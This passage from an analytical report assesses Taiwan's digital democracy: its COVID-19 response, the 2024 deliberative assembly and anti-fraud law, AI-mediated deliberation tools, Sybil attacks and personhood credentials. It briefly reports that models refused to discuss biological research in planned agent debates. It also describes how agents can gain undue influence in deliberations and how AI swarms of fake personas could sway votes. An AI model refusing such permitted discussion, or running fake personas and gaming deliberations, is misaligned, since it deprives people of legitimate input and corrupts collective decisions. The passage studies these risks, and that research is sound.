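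Since 2024, the parties have reached fewer compromises. The DPP kept the presidency in that year's elections but won only 51 of the 113 seats in parliament, against 52 for the Kuomintang (KMT) and eight for the smaller Taiwan People's Party. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Taiwan* (2026), the two opposition parties gave parliament new powers to summon and punish officials, tens of thousands of people protested, and the Constitutional Court struck down most of the changes. Parliament then required at least ten justices to hear a case when the court had only eight. In January 2025, parliament cut the proposed budget by an unprecedented 6.6%. The DPP's supporters tried to remove KMT legislators through recall elections, but voters rejected every attempt in July and August 2025.

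Neither vTaiwan nor Join had authority over the budget or the court, so it would be unfair to call this conflict a failed test of them. During those months, vTaiwan's few volunteers were discussing fraud and AI. But a decade of digital participation did not prevent this kind of conflict between the parties, and Ho had already concluded in 2022 that disputes rooted in ideology and party have "no technical solution".

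Tang seems to accept a version of this limit. In the 2020 interview, Tang said that vTaiwan works better the less any minister or member of parliament knows about a subject. That fits Terrence Chen's findings and the Uber case, which became harder once the taxi associations had found allies in the ruling party. A new technological danger might be a good subject for such a consultation if it takes place early. Rules on synthetic DNA, for example, would soon involve an industry with money at stake and experts who expect to decide, and petitioners in Taiwan have rarely had much success against either.

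## What do Taiwan's responses to COVID-19 and scam ads show?

The Uber dispute took four years to settle, and many dangers require a quicker response. Supporters of Plurality often cite two cases in which Taiwan acted much faster. It kept COVID-19 almost entirely out in 2020, and since 2024 it has driven most detectable scam ads off the big social media platforms. Citizens and the central state both acted in each case, so the cases are evidence for coordination without a central controller only to the extent that the citizens' actions produced these results.

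### Mask maps and a hotline

Taiwan's first warning of COVID-19 came from PTT, a popular online forum. In the early hours of 31 December 2019, a user reposted messages from doctors in Wuhan about a disease resembling SARS. An official at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw the post, and inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan that day.

By early February, shoppers were emptying the shelves of face masks. Howard Wu, a programmer in Tainan, built an online map where people could report which convenience stores still had masks. Tang took the idea to the premier, and the government began publishing the mask stock of more than 6,000 pharmacies, updated about every 30 seconds. Volunteers, many of them from g0v, turned the data into more than a hundred maps, chatbots and other tools.

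Open data also exposed mistakes. Some pharmacists handed out numbered tickets in the morning and the masks later, so the maps showed stock that other customers had already claimed. Pharmacists complained, and officials adjusted the system.

People could report other problems to 1922, a free government hotline. In April 2020, a caller said a boy didn't want to wear his pink mask to school because his classmates might laugh at him. The health minister and his colleagues then wore pink masks at their daily press conference.

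The maps and the hotline saved people time and probably made rationing easier to accept, but the supply of masks depended on the state. It banned exports on 24 January, requisitioned the factories' output, paid for new machines and sent soldiers to help on the production lines. Daily output rose from under 2 million masks to about 20 million in May. At first, residents could buy two a week at a fixed price, and pharmacists checked buyers' health insurance cards to enforce the limit.

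### The command centre

A Central Epidemic Command Center ran the response. It opened on 20 January 2020, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case, under a law that parliament had strengthened after the 2003 SARS outbreak. It could direct ministries and local governments, and an emergency act in February gave its head very broad powers. Taiwan barred visitors from Wuhan in January, from the rest of China in early February, and almost all foreigners without residence permits from 19 March. Anyone still allowed in had to quarantine for 14 days.

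The authorities enforced quarantine by tracking people's phones. Telecom companies estimated each phone's position from nearby masts, and local officials and the police received an alert if a phone left its quarantine area or went dead. Fines ran up to NT$1 million (over US$30,000). One migrant worker had to pay NT$100,000 for stepping into a hotel corridor for eight seconds.

Volunteers had more influence over a later tool. During an outbreak in May 2021, g0v members and officials designed a check-in system in which people scanned a code at a shop's entrance and sent a free text message to 1922. Shopkeepers never saw the visitor's number, and phone companies were supposed to delete the records after 28 days. Within weeks, a judge disclosed that police had used such messages in an ordinary criminal investigation. The system still relied on the state to limit its own use of the data.

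### Deaths and their explanation

Taiwan recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and went 253 days without a locally transmitted case. About 840 people died in 2021, nearly all after the outbreak that spring. When it began, the government had just shortened quarantine for aircrew to three days, and only about 1% of the population had received a vaccine dose. In 2022, as the Omicron variant spread and Taiwan stopped trying to eliminate the virus, more than 14,000 people died. Taiwan's death rate over the three years was still only about a fifth of the American rate.

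Taiwan's success in 2020 gave it time to vaccinate, but it used that time badly. In the spring of 2022, people over 75 were still less likely to be vaccinated than younger adults. Private groups did some of what the state had failed to do. In 2021, the chipmaker TSMC, the electronics company Foxconn with its founder's charity, and the Buddhist organisation Tzu Chi bought and donated 15 million doses.

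Early researchers mostly credited the state for Taiwan's response to COVID-19. C. Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook listed 124 government measures in the medical journal JAMA in March 2020. They stressed the command structure left over from SARS, border controls, and the rapid linking of health insurance and immigration records.

A later study in JAMA Internal Medicine, by Ta-Chou Ng and colleagues (2021), comes closer to separating the two contributions. It models how many people each infected person would infect, starting from 2.5 with no response. Finding cases, tracing their contacts and quarantining them would have cut this to 1.53, while masks and social distancing among the general population would have cut it to 1.30. Together they brought it down to 0.85. An outbreak shrinks only when the number is below 1, so neither set of measures would have been enough alone.

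People mostly wore masks and kept their distance without a lockdown, which counts in favour of an open society that trusts its members. But they could wear masks because the state had secured the supply, and the model leaves out the border closure, which kept most infections out of the country. The mask maps helped with a necessary part of the response, but it is hard to credit them with more than that.

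### The assembly of 23 March 2024

The scam ads are a better test of Plurality, because the government did hold a large public deliberation about them. Scammers were filling social media with fake endorsements from well-known people such as Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and AI made these much easier to produce. The Control Yuan found that regulation had failed to keep up with digital fraud and that the outlook was still poor in May 2024.

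The digital ministry, which Tang then headed, held an online citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot learn about an issue, discuss it and give their views. Tang also calls it an alignment assembly, meaning a public deliberation on how AI should behave or be governed. The fullest record is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. Organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and got 1,760 valid responses, just under 1%. From the respondents, they selected people to match the population by sex, age and region. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people took part in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people working in digital industries.

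The method was a deliberative poll, which surveys the same people before and after they discuss an issue. Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal. They met in groups of about ten on a platform from Stanford University, where software managed speaking time and prompted quiet members to talk. Each group chose questions for a panel of experts.

One of the four topics was whether large platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more closely. The other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to "information integrity", to help users maintain it and to raise standards for it.

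The participants were much better educated than the population. About 88% had a university education, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. They may therefore not have been the people who most needed protection from fraud.

Participants broadly supported regulation both before and after the discussion, so the results don't show that the discussion created this support. They clearly did reconsider their views, though. The share who wanted heavy fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harmed information integrity fell by 4.4 percentage points to 85.5%, and support for suspending offending AI systems fell by 6.9 points to 83.5%. The biggest change was in support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms, which dropped by 27.5 points to 55.6%.

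The survey did not make people choose between self-regulation and supervision, which was the hardest question on the agenda. In it, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both.

### Did the citizens' ideas become law?

Tang describes the process more simply. In one account, Tang says that three ideas survived a final vote, and that over 85% of participants were happy with the bundle and the rest could live with it. "So, it became law", Tang says. In a talk at Oxford in March 2026, Tang described groups that discussed how platforms should verify advertisers and who should be liable when a deepfake causes financial harm. Tang credited the later fall in scam ads to having given people a voice.

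The Ministry of Digital Affairs' report gives figures of around 85% for separate survey questions but contains no vote on a bundle. None of its results concerns advertisers' identities or liability for victims' losses, though the groups may well have discussed both, as Tang remembers. The ministry's news release, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, presented the event as a source of ideas for AI policy and did not mention a fraud law.

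The order of events also makes it unlikely that the assembly started the legislation:

- **July 2022 and May 2023.** The cabinet issued two sets of anti-fraud guidelines, according to the Ministry of Justice.
- **September 2023.** The interior ministry approved rules under which platforms had 24 hours to remove a fraudulent investment ad after a police notice, or pay NT$120,000 for each violation and five times as much after the fifth, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported.
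- **21 March 2024.** Two days before the assembly, the interior ministry said that it was drafting a special anti-fraud law and planned to send it to parliament in late April, according to the Taipei Times.
- **Early April.** The cabinet called several ministries together to work on the draft.
- **9 May.** The cabinet approved the bill. Tang attended the press conference, which the Taipei Times (2024) covered.
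- **12 July.** Parliament passed it, as Chung (2024) reported.

Tang has also credited the assembly with amendments to the law on digital signatures that parliament passed in May 2024. But the Taipei Times reported that on 7 March, before the assembly met, Tang was already urging legislators to pass them quickly.

The ministry's report links the assembly to the fraud bill, which it calls "recently proposed". The report dates from after 17 April, so this phrase does not show that the cabinet had settled its draft before the citizens met. Officials had almost seven weeks to use what they had heard. The bill's requirement to label deepfakes in ads fits the assembly's strong support for labelling AI content. Citizens also asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules.

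Most plausibly, the government had already decided to legislate, and the assembly gave it some ideas and good evidence that the public would support strict rules. That support may have helped the bill pass about two months after the cabinet approved it, even though the ruling party had lost its parliamentary majority two months before the assembly. But the opposition was also demanding action on fraud, so the bill might have passed as easily without the assembly.

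### What the Act makes platforms do

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect at the start of August 2024, or on 31 July according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, explains the duties of the large advertising platforms. The ministry has listed these as the platforms of Google, Meta, LINE and TikTok.

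A foreign platform must appoint a legal representative in Taiwan. It must verify who places and who pays for each ad, using methods that match the level of risk, such as digital signatures or bank account checks. The ad must normally name both. Ads that show an AI-generated likeness of a person must disclose this. The platform must also write a fraud prevention plan and publish a yearly report on the ads it has removed.

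A platform has 24 hours to remove or block a suspected scam ad once the authorities notify it. It must also suspend the advertiser's account and give the police the advertiser's details. A platform that fails to comply can share liability with the fraudster for the victims' losses. The duties to verify and disclose advertisers' identities began on 1 January 2025, more than nine months after the assembly, although Tang has said the law regulated the ads within two months.

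Winkler Partners puts fines at NT$200,000 to NT$10 million, while Shan (2024), in *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*, reports fines of up to NT$25 million for missing the 24-hour deadline. In serious cases, the government can slow or block a platform's traffic.

The Act orders companies to take down content that officials identify, so Tang draws too sharp a contrast in saying that Taiwan consulted the public to avoid resorting to censorship. Freedom House's *Taiwan* rates the country's internet as among the freest in Asia but criticises an opaque system for blocking websites, which briefly made sites hosted by WordPress unavailable. The cabinet's package of May 2024 also included a bill on police use of GPS trackers and fake phone masts. These powers may be justified, but they strengthen the state, and citizens need some way to check how it uses them.

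### Why Meta complied

Reuters obtained internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for an investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). They show that Meta knew verifying all advertisers would reduce fraud and that it could have done this in any country in under six weeks. But Meta estimated that doing it worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, so it decided to verify all advertisers only where a law forced it to.

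Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify financial advertisers. Meta asked for more time, got it, and still did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to comply before the deadline.

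The government later used its powers to fine Meta NT$1 million in May 2025 because two Facebook ads did not disclose who had placed and paid for them. In June it fined the company another NT$15 million.

Of the five parts of coordination capacity, the assembly helped with agreement and possibly with noticing which rules mattered. The state bound the companies to the rules and checked on them. Meta had resisted a weaker law that the same public supported, so public support alone evidently did not persuade the company.

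### How far did fraud fall?

The digital ministry has scanned advertising platforms for scams since December 2023. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026), its scans found the following:

| Type of scam ad | Peak week in 2024 | Weekly average, June 2026 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance and investment | 77,484 | 388 | 99% |
| Impersonation | 38,139 | 670 | 98% |

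These falls are too large to dismiss, but the figures probably overstate the policy's effect. They are measured from the worst single week and include only what the ministry's software recognises. In September 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs warned that fraudsters were rotating accounts and using AI to evade detection.

Other figures are less impressive. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29% in the markets that required it. The ministry's larger figures also reflect takedowns, other measures by the platforms and more than a year of further work. Meta says it removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or about 88,000 a week. That is more than the ministry's scans found in either category at its peak. Many of these ads may never have reached a user, but the volume suggests scammers have kept trying.

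Citizens have helped more with enforcing the law than with shaping it. The ministry's reporting website, which opened in September 2024, had received 1.1 million reports by July 2026, and officials confirmed that about half involved fraud. Eight people had each sent more than 10,000 reports. The ministry asks platforms to remove an average of over 20,000 items a month. This average includes earlier, worse months and other kinds of fraud, but it still casts some doubt on Tang's claim that deepfake investment scams are "all but solved".

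Financial losses matter more than the scam ads themselves, and they fell much less. Police figures show that the money lost to online scams dropped by about half in the first year of the government's campaign. In August 2025, the Taipei Times reported, the premier told parliament that investment scams had fallen by a similar proportion, from over 175 cases a day in August 2024 to about 87 in July 2025. All reported fraud had fallen by only about a fifth, from an average of 19,000 cases a month in 2024 to 15,000.

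Delayed discovery probably explains part of the gap. The premier said that nearly 95% of victims do not realise they have been scammed until six months later, so some of the cases from July 2025 began before platforms had to verify advertisers. The longer trend is hard to judge because the counts for 2023 and 2024 must measure different things. A legislator had earlier cited about 38,000 cases for all of 2023, which is only two months' worth at the 2024 rate.

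### Where did the fraud go?

Some fraud has probably moved from ads to private messages, or was there all along. LINE, mainly a messaging app, acted against 142,006 accounts involved in fraud between November 2024 and July 2026. For 2026, the ministry has asked platforms to warn users about suspicious messages, friend requests and links. The cabinet evidently still saw fraud as a problem in November 2025, when it proposed longer prison sentences and a lower threshold for large-scale fraud, according to the Taipei Times.

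Fraud also moved abroad. Many scammers buy ads in several countries at once, and when Meta's system blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, it showed the same ads more often elsewhere. According to a Meta document from March 2025, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too. A reporter wrote in the Taipei Times that when he later tried to place test scam ads, he found Taiwan and Singapore off limits because both require verification. He chose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil instead.

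Some of the scam ads kept out of Taiwan therefore moved to other countries, but nobody has measured how many. Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless it was "enforced globally". Taiwan could threaten to take away Meta's profits there, but it could not make other governments pass the same law, and Meta was lobbying against such laws elsewhere. In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped regulators write a voluntary charter, and a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the charter contained no new commitments.

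## Can AI help large numbers of people deliberate?

Taiwan's online assembly of 447 people met in groups of about ten, which is roughly the most that can have a good discussion. In an hour, ten people can each speak for six minutes, while a thousand people would get less than four seconds each. Written comments avoid this limit, but someone has to read them. An official who spent ten seconds on each of a million comments would need about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

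The political scientist James Fishkin calls the wider problem a trilemma between equality, mass participation and thoughtful discussion. Elections provide the first two, and citizens' assemblies provide equality and discussion for a few people. Thoughtful consultation can also be very slow. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the example of a new American system for allocating donated kidneys, which patients and doctors helped to improve through many rounds of consultation over 20 years. Language models can read a thousand opinions at once and draft a summary in seconds, so they might ease the limits on both the number of participants and the time needed.

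### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-tested system of this kind, the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The participants never talk to one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the steps for a group of about five:

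1. **Opinions.** Each person privately writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model drafts many "group statements" that try to express what the members have in common.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines these predictions and picks a winner.
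4. **A vote.** The members see several drafts that won such simulated elections and rank them. The same rule picks the group's statement.
5. **Critiques.** Each member privately writes what is wrong with it.
6. **Revision.** The models use the critiques to produce new statements, and the members vote again. They then choose between the old winner and the new one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one always wins. The researchers chose it because near-identical statements cannot split the vote. When they removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

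### Did it help people agree?

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, and people preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants rather than professionals, though they received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries.

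The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a split of four to one scores 60 points. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such change in every five groups. That is modest, but people who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change. Views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation may matter more than whether a person or a machine does it.

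The team repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. These sessions had no expert witnesses, and the machine does not check facts. That is a serious omission for a question about dangerous pathogens, because most people start with little knowledge of the subject.

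No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI mediation with human mediation and with no mediation, but it studies a commercial dispute between a human seller and a buyer played by AI.

Critics have focused on the machine's goal and its voting rule, the Schulze method. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method can let a slim majority override everyone else. In its example, a language model produces 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

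Their alternative gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of the participants all prefer the same 70% of the possible statements to a given one, that statement cannot win. Any minority larger than 1% could block the insult in the example. In tests on preferences that ChatGPT generated, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a minority should have been able to block. But the veto, like Polis's ranking, could also help 20 DNA suppliers among 120 participants block compulsory screening, if they ranked it below more than five sixths of the alternatives.

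*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a more basic criticism by the scholar Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not hold that organisers should steer a discussion toward consensus. The machine's designers reply that people may endorse a statement because it reports their disagreement fairly. The machine's statements can do this, but its models are still trained to increase approval.

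### Several statements instead of one

In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposes statements and predicts how well each one captures each person's view. A voting rule picks a list of statements that represents every sizeable group, instead of forcing everyone into a single statement.

Suppose 100 people want a list of five statements, each representing 20 of them. The program looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to its 20 strongest supporters, sets them aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. After five rounds, everyone has a statement.

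The procedure guarantees that if any 20 people would all rate some statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them will be assigned a statement that he or she rates 8 or higher. When the program sets aside the first member of this group, all 20 are still available, so it could have chosen the statement they all rate at least 8. If it chose a different one, all 20 people assigned to that statement, including this member, must also rate it at least 8.

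The guarantee protects only groups that are large enough. Among 120 people, a group of 20 suppliers would be large enough for a list of six statements but not for a list of five. The guarantee also depends on the language model predicting ratings perfectly and always finding the best statement, so Fish and colleagues tested the method in practice. They collected views on abortion policy from 100 Americans, reduced them to five statements, and matched each of 100 new participants to one of the five. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, built an engine named PROSE to produce such lists.

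A list of this kind would show a minister what the main groups want and where they clash, but the minister would still have to choose between them.

### Public consultations and a political party

Governments have mostly used AI for the simpler job of sorting and summarising comments. Polis had long needed this help. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) quotes Polis co-founder Colin Megill as saying that Polis conversations take a lot of work to moderate and that the results are often dense.

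In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to ask residents about the area's next 25 years. About 7,900 people took part, equivalent to a tenth of the city's population. They submitted roughly 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort and summarise the results. The average participant voted on about 130 ideas, or 3% of the total, so nobody could have known what the group as a whole thought without a summary. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. This agreement is encouraging, but it is easier to agree that a town needs better restaurants than to agree on who should pay for a costly precaution.

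In February 2025, California launched a similar programme, Engaged California, based partly on Taiwan's model. The state first used it to ask people affected by that winter's Los Angeles fires how the recovery should proceed.

In Japan, the software engineer Takahiro Anno made the idea part of an election campaign. He called it "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting. AI tools group and summarise large numbers of public comments so that a politician can absorb them. Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024, revised his manifesto in response to suggestions, and came fifth of 56 candidates with about 155,000 votes. He founded a party, Team Mirai, the following year. It won one seat in the upper house in July 2025 and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026. These results show that a party can win votes with this approach, but not how accurate its summaries were or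 how often public comments changed its policies.

### Agents that deliberate for people

All these methods still need people to write, vote or come back for another round. The newest proposal gives each person an AI agent that takes part on their behalf.

On Habermolt, a public website, an agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It can then join discussions on its own at regular intervals, submit an opinion, propose a shared statement and rank other agents' statements. The site recalculates the winning statement whenever anything changes. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) analysed the site when it had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

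Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions from memory and 0.649 for those that followed interviews, where 1 means identical, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. These results suggest that the language model's usual way of discussing a topic was replacing what the agent knew about its user.

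The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated how ready they were for policymakers to use, giving averages of 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale where 2 means a direction without specifics. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the agents' views less well.

A larger experiment followed. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, recruited 746 Americans to divide a budget between four priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three processes in random order, on different topics:

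| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues say that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches a questionnaire people filled in after each process, but by the ratings in the table, the agents closed only a little more than half of the gap. The agents came close to direct discussion on fairness. None of the three processes involved a discussion with other humans. When the researchers asked people whether they would prefer such a discussion to being represented by an agent, they were evenly split.

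Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. This is the best evidence so far of how closely agents match people, but it relies on participants' own impressions. Low and colleagues cite a stricter standard, under which a group should reach the same result with the agents as it would have with the people themselves. Neither experiment tested this.

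### Do models flatten minority views?

In small groups, the Habermas Machine did not underweight minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first group statements. That weight rose to 36% after participants critiqued the statements and the machine revised them.

The evidence from larger groups is less reassuring. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised Americans' opinions on ten public questions. The summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100. On two questions with 1,000 opinions each, the summaries represented people who thought they were in a minority less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the one about how AI changes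 people's lives.

The summaries also underrepresented people whose reasoning was unusual, and few of these people thought of themselves as a minority. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap in representation, so group size alone does not explain the result. The gaps are small, and newer models may do better. But a specialist who spots a new danger could easily be one of these outliers, and the summary might omit the warning.

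In 2026, Tessler and colleagues suggested nested discussions as a safeguard. A thousand people would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would produce a group statement. The machine would then be used to find agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally between the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level and see where an objection disappeared. Nobody has shown that this works, and small losses could add up. If each of the three levels dropped a tenth of the objections that reached it, about 27% would be gone by the end.

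### Do they steer opinion?

When people used the Habermas Machine, the majority side grew in about 30% of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no clear link between how many of the machine's statements leaned one way and how far groups moved. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not rule out a slight bias, which could matter if one system mediated for millions of people.

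AI can also help people discuss politics without changing their views. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested rewordings during online political arguments. Users could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though their own positions on policy did not change.

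When agents deliberate on people's behalf, the participants themselves may steer the outcome. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it spoke later, or if its instructions told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. A wealthy or well-informed participant could exploit all of this. In the main experiment, 80% of people were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

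Some of these advantages are easy to limit. Organisers could give every agent the same model and the same number of words, and vary the speaking order. For AI mediators, Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct the system's predictions of how they would rank each draft. A human mediator could also edit the drafts before anyone votes.

### Can AI answer for people who have not reflected?

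Discussion is supposed to change people's opinions as well as record them. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that most of these platforms offer improved surveys instead, and calls the result an "engineers' democracy". Revel and Pénigaud likewise find that few of the tools invite people to reconsider their beliefs.

The experiment with pluralistic agents partly answers this complaint. Participants moved an average of 13.9% of their own budget between priorities after an agent had debated for them, compared with 15.4% after taking part in the debate themselves. Being interviewed or reading the result may have made them think. But they were paid volunteers who had agreed to follow the whole process, whereas Habermolt's users mostly did not check what their agents had said. Only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion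 through an agent had ever revised one. Correcting an agent's memory did not change the opinions it had already given in other discussions.

Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about the action by their agent that is most likely to have misrepresented them. Low and colleagues suggest asking for corrections while people are already using the site, and more urgently when the risk of error is high. A stronger rule would be to count an agent's opinion only after its user has been interviewed on the topic and approved the text. Users would have to do some of the work that agents are meant to save them, but it would be harder to present a model's guesses as public support.

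Revel and Pénigaud would go further and keep all such tools away from binding decisions. They compare the results to a compass, which can help a society find its direction but should not determine its route. This seems right for agents at present, because nobody knows how often they would make the same decisions as their users.

The case for agents is strongest where people cannot take part directly. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could consider confidential information that governments and companies cannot share with the public. A method for making a dangerous virus is one example. But people who cannot see the evidence cannot judge whether their agents used it well. Existing safeguards can also block discussion. Models refused to discuss biological research, which removed 53 of the 6,000 planned discussions between agents.

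## How can collective decisions tell people from AI agents?

A debate between people's AI agents should count only if each agent acts for a real person. An agent's messages don't show whether it does, and a single operator could run thousands of agents for people who do not exist. Petitions, polls and quadratic votes have the same weakness, because they count every account as a person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 public consultation on repealing its net neutrality rules.

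A Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many, can still work against bridging, but the attacker needs fake accounts that seem to belong to the opposing group. In the earlier Polis example, statement A lost to statement B by 0.21 to 0.51 because only 4 of the 20 people in the small group supported it. Suppose a supporter of A creates 80 accounts that back A but otherwise vote like the small group. If Polis places them in that group, A's score rises to 0.78, while B's stays at about 0.52.

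### Douceur's proof and AI swarms

Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, in a network where computers are identified only through messages, one computer can pose as several unless a "logically centralized" authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different machine. The only exceptions require conditions that no large network could meet.

A network might test newcomers by giving each one a task that uses all its computing power. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much power can pass as 1,000 machines. The network also has to test everyone at the same time, or one machine can retake the test under new names. The network might instead admit anyone whom three existing members vouch for, but then three false members can vouch for as many others as they like.

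*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* treats trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. Douceur's proof assumes that participants have no physical contact, so it does not rule out methods that rely on people meeting in person.

AI makes false identities much cheaper to maintain. Russia's Internet Research Agency used human labour for its 2016 campaign on Twitter. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and they found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Tang and Bostrom, expect swarms of AI agents to have a much larger effect. They describe one operator running thousands of personas, each with its own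 style and posting schedule. The personas join communities, stay for long periods, test which messages work and create the illusion that most people already agree.

The article is mainly a forecast, and it acknowledges that field experiments on online manipulation have found small changes in attitudes, if any. Those findings are less reassuring for a vote or a Polis conversation than for a news feed, because fake voters can change the result without persuading anybody.

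One proposed defence is to look for accounts that act together in improbable ways. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarises this as detecting "statistically unlikely consensus". But bridging tools are designed to find unexpected agreement between opposed groups, so a detector might flag their best results. It would also sometimes mistake real people for bots, which is more serious when they lose a vote than when they lose a post.

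### Checking that someone is one person

The alternative is to check that participants are people before counting them. A pseudonym party is an event at which everyone present gets one anonymous credential. A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

| Method | Stops people registering twice? | What it reveals | Who may miss out | Weakest point |
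| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State digital identity | Usually, within one country | Legal identity | Foreigners and people without papers | The state and its register |
| Iris scans | Mostly, with some errors | Body data that nobody can change | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one | The company and its devices |
| Webs of trust | Poorly | Who knows whom | People with few connections | A few dishonest members |
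| Pseudonym parties | Yes, if the organisers are honest | Presence at a place and time | People who cannot attend | The organisers of each event |
| Personhood credentials | As well as the issuer's own check does | Only that a person holds one | People whom no issuer accepts | The issuer |

States already keep registers of their people, which many services depend on. *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026) reports that US Social Security has 105 million online accounts, and that two identity services, Login.gov and ID.me, control access to them.

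Online checks of identity documents are easier to fool than a register. In *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford gives black-market prices of $15 for a passport scan, $1,000 for a forged passport good enough for online checks and about $15,000 for a genuine one. Video calls help less now that AI can generate a convincing face. Comparing each document with state records would catch many forgeries, but the state might then learn who had taken part.

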